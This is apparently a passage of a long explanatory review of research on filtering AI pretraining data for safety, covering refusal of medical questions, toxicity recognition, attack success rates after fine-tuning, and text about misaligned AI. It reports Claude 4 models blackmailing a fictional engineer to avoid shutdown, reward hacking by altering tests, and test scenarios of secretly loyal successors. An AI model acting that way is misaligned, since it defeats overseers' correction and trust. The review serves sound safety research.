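- With token removal, which replaces medical words with a placeholder, the model refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. It showed no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- With loss masking, which lets the model read medical words but doesn't train it to predict them, the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model.
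- With document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction properly.

The unfiltered model was a weak baseline. It refused at most half of the health questions, since the model trained with token removal refused twice as many. With more thorough training, the unfiltered model might refuse nearly all of them, and token removal would then have less of an advantage.

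Document filtering also failed partly because of the form of the refusal. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to refuse with a special marker instead of a sentence. The document-filtered model then refused few ordinary requests, though it still refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Token removal again gave the best results.

Rathi and Radford think the models learn to separate text they were trained on from text they weren't. That could explain the ranking. After token removal, a health question is full of words the model has almost never seen, so it is easy to spot. The unfiltered model can recognise medical text because it has learned about medicine. Document filtering leaves some medical words in the corpus, so medical text may be neither unfamiliar enough nor familiar enough for the model to pick out.

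### Strange words and familiar words

Rathi and Radford use the same idea to reconcile their results with those on toxicity. A model that has never been trained on medicine can refuse a medical question simply because the words are unfamiliar. But a model trained on text filtered for toxicity has still read nearly all the words people use in insults, in harmless contexts, so it has to recognise an insult by how the words are used.

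A simple example is the sentence "People like you should go back where you came from." Every word in it is common, so a filter that removed every abusive page would still leave all of them in the corpus. The model would lack examples of people using those words to drive someone away.

Rathi and Radford tested part of this explanation by fitting probes to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease. If filtered models recognise medicine only because it is unfamiliar, they should struggle to tell these two subjects apart, since both are unfamiliar. The models trained with token filtering did worse on this test than the unfiltered and document-filtered models, although they could tell either subject from non-medical text about as well as the others.

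This supports the explanation, but they ran the test only on their smallest models, which had 61 million parameters. Small filtered models also did worse than unfiltered ones at the broader task of identifying whether a token was medical, and that gap closed as model size increased. The gap might also close for neurology and infectious disease, so their conclusion that filtering rules out fine control over several removed subjects is less certain than their main result.

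Longpre and colleagues' scores only partly fit this explanation. If filtering weakens a model's judgement of familiar words, scores should fall most on subtle hostility without slurs, which ToxiGen was built to test. But the strictest filter hardly affected ToxiGen scores and lowered DynaHate scores the most. ToxiGen may be a poor test of this point after fine-tuning, because machine-written examples can share stylistic patterns that a classifier learns from the labels. Li and colleagues tested models on ToxiGen without such fine-tuning and found that adding toxic text to the training data improved detection.

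The reconciliation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated the difference it depends on. The toxicity and medicine experiments also differed in their filters, models and tests. Neither team removed toxic words token by token and then repeated the medical experiments, or removed medical content and then tested for abusive uses of medical language.

A model that refuses whatever looks unfamiliar might also refuse harmless questions about other things it has rarely seen, such as an obscure craft, or questions in a dialect that a filter has largely removed. The ordinary requests Rathi and Radford used wouldn't reveal this, because they came from a general collection of instructions and were mostly about familiar things.

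### When intent matters more than the subject

Refusing all questions on a subject can work when almost nobody needs help with it. A developer could train a public chatbot to refuse every question about enhancing a dangerous virus, and Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering the pretraining data needn't interfere with that training. The same policy would suit medicine poorly, because most medical questions come from people with good reasons to ask.

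A carer and a poisoner might both ask which tablets dissolve in food without a noticeable taste. Their questions would be nearly the same, so a model has to look for other evidence, such as an earlier remark that the person taking the tablets mustn't find out. Some misuse involves no special subject. A fraudulent email is written to look like a real one from a bank, and a message that pressures a teenager to keep a secret may contain only everyday words.

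In these cases a model needs examples of how people deceive and threaten one another, so the evidence on toxicity is more relevant than the evidence on medicine. The toxicity evidence suggests that heavy filtering could make misuse harder for a model to spot. This is an extrapolation, because the tests measured whether a model could recognise a single piece of text as offensive, not whether it could tell what a user intended to do.

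A model that knows nothing about a subject can also do less harm if it misjudges a question about that subject. But O'Brien and colleagues found that such a model can still use information from its prompt, so it may still need to judge whether a request about that information is harmful.

Recognising a harmful request doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on 138 models that had been further trained on harmless data, which can weaken a model's refusals. The researchers applied a probe from each original model to its retrained versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with at least 97.7% accuracy in every retrained version, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

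In the models whose refusals had weakened, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests faded before the answer began, and at the last token before the answer the typical model kept only 38% of the original separation. The experiment didn't involve filtered pretraining data, but it shows that a model can lose its refusals without losing its ability to recognise harm. Testing whether a filtered model refuses harmful requests therefore can't settle whether it recognises them as harmful.

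### Moderation models built on filtered data

Companies often build moderation models, which flag harmful posts or requests, by training a general pretrained model on labelled examples. If filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data made the pretrained model worse at recognising such text, the moderation model may also be worse at this.

No known test from 2026 compares moderation models built on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. The closest is still an older experiment by Longpre and colleagues, who trained each of their models as a toxicity classifier. After 10,000 training steps with 128 labelled examples per step, the models pretrained on filtered text still did worse than those pretrained on unfiltered text. The labelled examples therefore didn't fully make up for the missing pretraining data, at least at 1.5 billion parameters.

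The recent work closest to this question is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text judged safe. For the others, they added material made from harmful web pages, including versions rewritten to explain the danger and, in some models, passages tagged as potentially unsafe. They introduced this material at the start of training, or after 20% or 60% of it.

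When models began training on the added material earlier, a probe could separate safe from harmful web text more cleanly in their final layer. The effect was clearest with the tags, which is unsurprising, since predicting a tag trains the model to recognise harmful text. The experiment suggests that developers may be able to preserve recognition without keeping harmful pages in their original form. But it compared explained or labelled harmful text with no harmful text, so it doesn't show how either would compare with leaving the raw pages in.

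Rathi and Radford's reassuring results may not carry over to newer methods that actively push a model away from the removed text instead of only leaving it unfamiliar. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of a corpus and also trained their models at intervals to predict some of the deleted documents badly. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much medical text to regain the lost ability as a model trained with filtering alone, although that was still only about 2 million tokens. Their main experiments measured knowledge and how much retraining restored it, not recognition or refusal.

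A company can use different training data for its chatbot and its moderation model. It could pretrain the chatbot's model on filtered text, then train a copy of that model on the deleted text and turn the copy into a classifier. HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited, was made in a similar way using abusive Reddit posts. Training the copy would take far less compute than pretraining a second model, but it is unknown how much of the lost ability to detect harmful text it would restore.

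## Does deleting harmful text make a model less willing to do harm?

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply. Whether it complies depends on its *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as producing insults or helping with harmful requests. Filtering can change some propensities. For example, Longpre and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter halved their model's toxic output.

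Deletion seems to do much less to make a model refuse harmful requests. In the main experiment on this question, a model trained only on text judged safe complied with them slightly more often than a model trained on everything. Models did better when researchers rewrote or labelled harmful text instead of deleting it.

### Labelling harmful text

Korbak, Shi and colleagues used labelling in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored training text automatically and put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score reached a threshold (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). To get acceptable text from the finished model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

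If a share *h* of the corpus is bad, the probability of a piece of text in the whole corpus is

*p*(text) = (1 − *h*) × *p*(text | good) + *h* × *p*(text | bad).

A model trained on the unlabelled corpus learns this mixture. After deletion, it can learn only *p*(text | good). With labels, it learns both parts separately, and the marker selects which one it uses. With perfect labels and unlimited data, models trained by either method would produce the same good text, but the one trained with labels would also have learned what bad text looks like.

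Korbak and colleagues compared five methods: labelling, deletion, two that gave text less weight in training the worse it scored, and one that trained the model to make bad text less likely. Labelling generally gave the best combination of general ability and acceptable output. However, deletion gave better results on a programming test, and the last method held up better against attempts to provoke toxic output.

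Labelling an observation is slightly different from giving it less weight. If Anscombe's researcher measured a visitor by mistake, he could cross out the height, count it as half a reading, or write "visitor" beside it. Labelling is like the third option, which keeps the visitor's height from distorting the estimate for employees but still lets the researcher use it to learn about visitors.

Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA tried a similar method in 2023, adding either a toxicity score or a written statement about toxicity to training samples. These early experiments are now mainly of historical interest because Korbak and colleagues' models had only around 100 million parameters, and neither team's method was meant to teach a chatbot to refuse requests.

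### How Safety Pretraining works

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined deletion, rewriting, labels and examples of refusal. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, starting from a corpus of 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, mathematics, code and synthetic text.

The researchers began by scoring the text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample, and the researchers used 10,000 labelled examples to train a small classifier. They also had a larger language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, score the text, and gave each page the higher of the two scores. This catches more of the harmful pages, but it also gives many harmless pages a score above 0. Some of the models they tried as scorers made odd mistakes. One gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, because the article joked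 about a "glowing ball" in the sky.

Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote unsafe pages to explain the danger or give context. The rewrites, which included podcasts and classroom lectures, came to about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a parent explains to a child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and were often connected to racism. The excerpt printed in the paper leaves out the city, the year and the souvenir trade.

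Rewriting harmful text resembles the way Huber's estimator treats an extreme reading, because both keep the observation but make it less extreme. For the readings 20, 21, 21, 22, 22 and 60, the estimator gives 21.6. This equals the ordinary average after replacing the 60 with 23.6, the furthest value the method allows. Huber's formula determines the replacement exactly, but a language model has to generate the replacement text and can lose facts or add mistakes.

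For the most harmful pages, which scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations where a user makes a harmful request and an assistant politely declines and explains why. They then turned these conversations into articles about the ethics of the request and called the articles moral education.

Finally, they inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of each passage's length. The model learned to predict this marker where text was harmful. During generation, a method called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can bypass this protection by generating text without SafeBeam.

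### Attack success before and after harmless training

All the models then went through similar post-training, which included examples of refusals. The researchers measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful prompts for which a model produced the harmful content. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, so they measured the rate again after training the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

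Maini and colleagues report these rates:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety Pretraining | Safety Pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After mathematics training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Ordinary post-training alone brought the rate close to zero, so the pretraining measures made little difference until someone trained the models further. The measures are therefore most relevant to open-weight models and to companies that let customers retrain a model.

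After the mathematics training, the safety-pretrained model complied with 23.0% of the harmful prompts, up from 0.7%. It kept more of its refusals than the model with ordinary pretraining, whose compliance rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%. Still, the paper is generous in describing the safety-pretrained models as highly robust, with only a marginal increase. The rate stayed below 10% only with SafeBeam.

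### What deletion did by itself

To separate the effects of the different measures, Maini and colleagues trained models with progressively more of them. They report the following attack success rates after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only text scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
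| The above plus moral education | 23.0% |

The last model's rate is 20.0% in the paper's text but 23.0% in the chart, and the chart's figure matches the earlier comparison. This ablation doesn't include rates from before the mathematics training, so it can't show whether the model trained only on safe text learned refusal less well in post-training or lost it more easily afterwards.

Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering for safety alone increases risk, because a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. The evidence for an increase is fairly weak, so the safer conclusion is that deletion didn't help. If each model had been tested on a separate set of independent prompts, it would take about 740 prompts per model for a difference of five percentage points to exceed the usual margin for chance. Random variation between training runs could add more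 uncertainty.

The filter was also unusually strict. It kept only pages that scored 0, although the scoring method often gave harmless pages a higher score. Most developers would be more interested in deleting only pages that scored 4 or 5, but the ablation did not include a model trained on data filtered that way. Its result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a lenient filter that removes the worst text but keeps frank discussions of crime, war or abuse.

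Adding rewritten pages lowered the rate by about ten points compared with safe text alone, and adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5. These effects are larger, but their cause isn't fully clear. The refusal conversations closely resemble the requests in the safety tests, so the models may have benefited from more practice at refusing, regardless of what they learned from the harmful pages. Training another model on the same conversations after pretraining, instead of during it, would be a useful comparison.

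Maini and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the harmfulness marker. After the mathematics training, attacks succeeded about 30% of the time on a model that first saw the marker in post-training, compared with about 8% when the marker was in the pretraining data. But the 8% figure appears to come from a model with the full set of measures and SafeBeam, while the other model had ordinary pretraining, so some of the difference may come from the rewritten pages and refusals.

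These changes to the training data didn't reduce the models' general ability much. Their averages over nine standard tests were between 42.7% and 43.5%. Rewriting didn't clearly preserve factual knowledge, although that was one of its aims. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained on all the text scored 35.2%, the model trained on safe text 34.6%, and the model trained with rewritten pages 33.0%.

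### When to introduce harmful material

In a January 2026 follow-up, Sam and colleagues tested when in pretraining a developer should introduce these measures. They compared starting at the beginning, after 20% of the training tokens, after 60%, and never. Each model trained only on safe text until the measures began.

With ordinary text generation, starting the measures after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually produced the safest models, both before and after post-training. The model trained entirely on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining. After the researchers trained the models on mathematics problems, starting at 20% worked best.

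SafeBeam, by contrast, worked best when the tags were there from the start, probably because the model had more practice at predicting them. But against automatically generated strings designed to break a model's refusals, it worked much better when the tags were introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference against this attack. The best time to start therefore depends on how people will use the model and which attacks the developer expects.

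Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety. They acknowledge that starting earlier also means training on more of the added material. If it is introduced 60% of the way through training, it appears during only the last 240 billion of the 600 billion tokens. More material didn't consistently make the models safer, so quantity alone doesn't explain the results. But a late start could still help because it involves less synthetic text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. A fairer test would hold the amount constant and change only when the material appears.

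In the follow-up, the model that saw the added material from the start also did better on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 12.7% compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. In the original experiment, however, rewriting had slightly lowered the score. The scores in the two experiments are so far apart that the testing procedures probably differed, and it remains unclear whether rewritten pages help a model remember facts.

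The two studies aren't independent evidence against deletion, because they share most of their researchers and use the same model design, added datasets and safety tests. The follow-up didn't train a model on the original harmful pages without labels or rewriting, so it supports adding explained or labelled harmful text to safe text but isn't evidence for leaving raw harmful text in.

### Image models trained on 0% unsafe images

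In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of deletion on text-to-image models. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 8 million images each, varying the share of unsafe images. They used a classifier called LlavaGuard to identify unsafe images in categories such as violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to produce unsafe images.

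| Unsafe images in training | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Deletion reduced unsafe output, but most of it remained. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time, so deletion made a difference only when someone was trying to get an unsafe image. Deletion did not measurably reduce image quality.

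The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe when the set held 7.94 million images and 26.2% when it held 1 million. In Souly and colleagues' experiments with planted documents, the number mattered more than the share. Those documents taught a specific response that nothing else in the corpus contradicted, whereas a general tendency may depend more on the overall mix of training data.

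### Were missed images to blame?

A set labelled 0% unsafe may still contain unsafe images that LlavaGuard missed. To test this, Friedrich and colleagues ran three more classifiers on the images, removed every image that any of the four flagged, and trained new models on the stricter sets. They also trained models on real photographs, because the original images had come from other image generators.

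| Training images | Number of images | Unsafe images produced |
|---|---|---|
| Safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers | 6.69 million | 13.6% |
| Safe according to LlavaGuard, smaller set | 769,000 | 15.3% |
| Safe according to all four classifiers, smaller set | 769,000 | 13.8% |
| Real photographs, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1% |

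The stricter filter removed nearly 15% of the images LlavaGuard had passed, but unsafe output fell by only three points. With equal numbers of images, it fell by only 1.5 points. Using real photographs increased unsafe output, so the problem wasn't limited to synthetic images.

Friedrich and colleagues also note that only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by at least two of the three additional classifiers. They consider that far too few to explain the remaining unsafe output, but in their main experiment, adding 1.2% unsafe images raised unsafe output by four points, so a missed 1% could matter too. The retrained models are better evidence, though they can't rule out that all four classifiers missed some unsafe images.

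Some of the unsafe output came from the text encoder, a separate model that turns the prompt into numbers. It has its own training data, and the filter was not applied to it. Replacing the encoder with SafeCLIP, which was trained to ignore unsafe concepts, lowered the 0% model's unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Friedrich and colleagues think much of the rest comes from the image generator's ability to combine harmless things. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red paint may be able to combine them into an image of a stabbing.

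Later training undid much of the benefit of deletion. The researchers trained the models further on about 3,100 attractive images that all four classifiers rated safe. The 0% model's rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and the 9.6% model's rose from 26.4% to 32.2%, so the gap between them shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. A much shorter run on the same images also raised the 0% model's rate by 8.7 points.

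The researchers suggest that this training made the models better at drawing realistic images, including unsafe ones. If so, the models became more able to produce unsafe images, not more willing. An image generator of this kind isn't trained to refuse requests and draws what the prompt describes as well as it can. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a chatbot trained on filtered text will refuse a harmful request.

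### Knowledge and propensity

Maini and colleagues had found that deleting harmful text didn't help with harmful requests, and Li and colleagues had found that including some 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress later. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had to explain why deletion worked so well in their own experiment, where it kept weapons-related biology out of a model even after long retraining.

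O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that deletion works for knowledge, such as scientific facts, because knowledge is precise and comes from a small part of the training data. It works poorly for propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need precise facts to behave in these ways.

If a user asks how to grow a dangerous virus, a model that is willing to comply but lacks the knowledge will give a useless answer. If the user instead asks for an insulting message to send to a colleague, any model that writes well can produce one, even if it was trained on little abusive text, using its knowledge of what words mean and what people tend to be sensitive about.

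Post-training also teaches a model to do what users ask. Complying with a harmful request is the same behaviour, so a model can learn it entirely from harmless examples. The model has to learn refusal as an exception, and deleting harmful text may remove examples of what it should refuse.

### Tests on the Safety Pretraining models

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' chat models, one with ordinary pretraining and one trained on filtered text. They attacked both models in several ways and had GPT-4o judge the answers to 250 harmful requests on whether the model tried to comply and whether its answer would work.

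The filtered models were substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered ones to attacks whose prompts contained examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They were only slightly more resistant to an attack in which the researchers trained the models on 3,900 examples of compliance for about 1,200 steps. By contrast, models trained on data from the researchers' biology filter had withstood 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers.

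They also tried adding safeguards after pretraining. Circuit breaking, which they had also tried on biology, was effective. Training the models to give plausible but incorrect answers to harmful requests failed, as had their attempt to teach false biology.

These results fit the hypothesis, but they come from two small models, and O'Brien and colleagues caution that much larger models may not behave the same way. The biology and compliance experiments also used different models, filters and tests, which could explain some of the difference in durability.

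The effects of retraining on harmless data also support the hypothesis. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the missing biology in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. But in Maini and colleagues' experiment, training on school mathematics brought back a great deal of compliance with harmful requests, including in the model trained only on safe text. Mathematics problems can't teach a model missing facts about viruses, but training on them rewards the model for answering every question, which may be enough to weaken its refusals.

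The image experiment offers some support too. The share of unsafe training images strongly affected how often models produced nudity and sexual content, but had no clear effect on hate or self-harm. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs to have seen a naked body to draw one well, but can make a humiliating image by combining ordinary things. That would explain why deletion works better for nudity.

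### What the hypothesis leaves unexplained

O'Brien and colleagues count toxicity as a propensity, yet Longpre and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues both found that deleting toxic text reduces toxic output. The hypothesis is more plausible if it is about how easily someone can bring a behaviour back, rather than how often the model shows it by default. For example, a model that rarely swears may still start swearing after a few examples in its prompt.

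The claim that knowledge comes from a small part of the data also has exceptions. Most of the documents in Rathi and Radford's corpus contained medical words, yet their filters kept most medical knowledge out of the models. How well filtering works may depend more on how precise the knowledge is than on how rare it is. A model can't work out the right dose of a drug from general knowledge of English, whether many documents mention the dose or few.

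Filtering doesn't always keep knowledge out, either. Maiwald and colleagues cheaply restored it to their protein models by retraining them. Because they used the missing data itself, this doesn't contradict the hypothesis, but it limits how much protection we can expect from filtering.

Many dangerous abilities are hard to classify. Running a fraud takes some facts about banks, but also skill at persuasion, which a model can learn from novels, advertisements and ordinary conversation. Writing malicious software uses mostly the same skills as writing useful software. We can't use the hypothesis to predict how much deletion would help in these cases without first measuring how much of the ability depends on text a filter could remove.

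It also doesn't explain why rewritten and labelled text helped. Such text could teach a model to recognise harm, give it practice at refusing, or increase the share of text written in a careful tone. Which explanation is right matters in practice. If the benefit comes from practice at refusing, for instance, a developer could add refusals and still delete the harmful pages.

### What would refute it

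A direct test would train three models of the same size on different versions of one corpus. Researchers would remove a subject, such as virology, from the first version and a behaviour, such as people helping each other commit fraud or harass someone, from the second. From the third, they would remove the same amount of text at random. They would then give all three models the same post-training, and afterwards retrain them on unrelated text and on small amounts of the deleted material.

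The hypothesis predicts that unrelated training won't restore knowledge of the subject, and that the behaviour will return almost as easily as in the model with random deletions. It would be wrong about propensities if restoring the behaviour through retraining or examples in the prompt were about as hard as reteaching the subject. It would be wrong about knowledge if precise facts came back after training on text that didn't contain them.

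The researchers would have to decide what counts as knowledge or as a propensity before seeing the results. Otherwise they could classify whatever deletion removed as knowledge and whatever survived as a propensity, and no result could count against the hypothesis.

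## Should text about AI misbehaviour be removed as well?

Pretraining corpora also contain a lot of text about AI, such as film plots in which computers turn on their makers and research papers on how future systems might deceive their developers. Most of this text contains no abusive language or instructions for making weapons, so toxicity and weapons filters would usually leave it in. Some researchers worry that a model trained on it could learn to behave like the machines described there.

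In the main experiment on this question, models chose bad actions somewhat less often when researchers removed nearly all text about AI. Adding text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect. Removing text may also have a drawback, because the same text contains much of what a model could learn about why people object to these actions.

### The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis

Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training models on text about misaligned AIs makes them more misaligned. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described this worry in a March 2025 essay. He still calls it "pretty hypothetical" in the Transformer article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

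During pretraining, a model learns to predict how many kinds of characters speak and act. Developers later tell it that it is an AI assistant, and its predictions for that character depend partly on the stories and forecasts about AI in its training data. If the AIs in those stories usually resist being switched off, the model may predict that an AI is likely to resist.

Safety researchers write some of this text when they publish detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. Their warnings may well be accurate, so a developer can't justify removing them as errors.

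### Removing nearly everything about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected data in a late stage of pretraining called midtraining.

The researchers used a blocklist to remove text about AI. Some terms, such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "large language models", were enough to remove a page. Others, such as "robot", counted only if the page also contained a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They replaced the flagged pages with repeats of the remaining ones, so filtering didn't reduce the number of training tokens.

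The blocklist was written to favour recall over precision, with the aim of catching all 230 documents in a hand-labelled set of 529 that were about misaligned AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. Its negative words included "goals", so it could also have removed a report on a robot football match. It also removed neutral and favourable text about AI, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the hostile text.

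Two more models were trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents included news articles, lectures and film summaries, each about an AI facing a difficult choice. One model's documents described AIs that behaved well, often after considering the bad option and explaining why they rejected it. The other's described AIs that behaved badly.

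The test had 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Articles and podcasts were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers had generated synthetic documents to match these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

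### Removal and addition compared

The researchers also trained a model on filtered text with the good examples added, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action, before and after identical post-training:

| Training text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
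| AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| AI text removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |

On the article questions, removing AI text lowered the rate by about 14 points before post-training, while adding good examples to unfiltered text lowered it by about 36. After post-training, the reductions were 4 and 22 points, and doing both worked slightly less well than only adding the examples.

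The exact figures depend on the prompt. When the researchers told the post-trained models "You are an AI assistant", removal alone improved results by about 10 points and addition alone by about 29. Doing both was 2 points better than addition alone. Across the prompts, removal made little difference once the training data included good examples.

Even the benefit of removal alone may be smaller than it looks. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose by position, which would push its score towards 50% even if it had no preference for bad behaviour. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs.

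The results for the bad examples are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Before post-training, these examples raised the rate of bad choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions but barely changed it on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered model. This resembles the earlier finding that some 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress. But when the researchers added bad examples only during midtraining, the model still behaved worse than the unfiltered one after post-training, making bad choices on 44.6% of the article questions.

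No version of the training data protected the models against later harmful training. The researchers trained the finished models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. All four main models became broadly misaligned, including the one whose training data included good examples.

### The objection about lost context

A commenter on an early version of the study accepted that removing text about AI might make a model behave better at first, but he expected problems later, because a model learns mostly from that text which AI actions people consider good or bad. His main example was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check its code.

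A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often. But even if it cheats once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, it still cheats about 100 times over a million attempts in training, and each success earns a reward that makes cheating more likely. It then matters what else the model learns from the reward. If it has read about reward hacking, it may learn only that a faulty test can be beaten. Without that context, it may learn a more general disregard for what people want and may also be less likely to notice and correct what it is doing.

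The objection is plausible but largely untested. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training in which reward hacking usually arises, so their results can't show whether a filtered model would respond worse to faulty rewards.

Removing this text could also make a model worse at recognising misbehaviour in others, just as heavy toxicity filtering made models worse at recognising abuse. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, an earlier proposal to remove or rewrite text that shows deception or power-seeking, concedes that the resulting model might be worse at detecting deception.

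The researchers replied that they didn't expect to recommend removing text about AI. They added that a model trained without it would understand AI much less well, and so would be worse at helping with safety research or advising policymakers. They preferred to add good examples, such as stories in which an AI trained with faulty rewards learns to cheat but otherwise remains good. The commenter liked this approach much more.

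Several of the same researchers later tested a related idea in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). They invented a token to stand for a special setting in which AIs may misbehave, and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs behave normally outside this setting. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with the token in its instructions, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but hadn't been trained on the documents. On tests of other misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%.

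So what a model has read can limit what it learns from bad training, as the objection assumes. But the method didn't work reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training could bring back the bad behaviour even without the token. A simpler method, telling the model during the bad training that it is supposed to give harmful advice, worked at least as well.

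Another commenter doubted that imitation was the main danger. They argued that an AI with goals of its own has a reason to seek power whatever it has read, because power helps with almost any goal. Good examples might then hide the early signs of misalignment without preventing it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives some support to the narrower point that safe text doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. It describes an artificial medical setting in which models combined what they had learned from entirely safe text into unsafe behaviour, though the experiment didn't involve power-seeking.

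### What Anthropic added to Claude's training

Anthropic has trained its own models on added text. In tests where an AI faced replacement, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which consisted largely of chat conversations. They think that in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, probably including science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

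Training models on stories about AIs behaving well and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in the best result. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

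Anthropic didn't delete any stories about hostile AI in these experiments. The results show that added text can change how a model behaves, and they are consistent with fiction having contributed to the problem, but they aren't evidence that removing the fiction would have helped. The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so the experiments didn't test whether the effect would last if cheating were rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues say they aren't claiming that their methods would prevent reward hacking.

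Another of their results fits the objection about lost context. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an AI turned down chances to misbehave, but this lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the conversations also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Explanations of why an action is wrong seem to teach a model something that examples of good behaviour alone don't, and a filter for AI misbehaviour would remove many of these explanations.

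Tice and colleagues tried stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but these worked much less well than their documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that novels spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply the lessons elsewhere. Anthropic used larger models and had its stories describe the characters' reasons, and either could explain why fiction was more useful in its experiments.

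### Replications and failures

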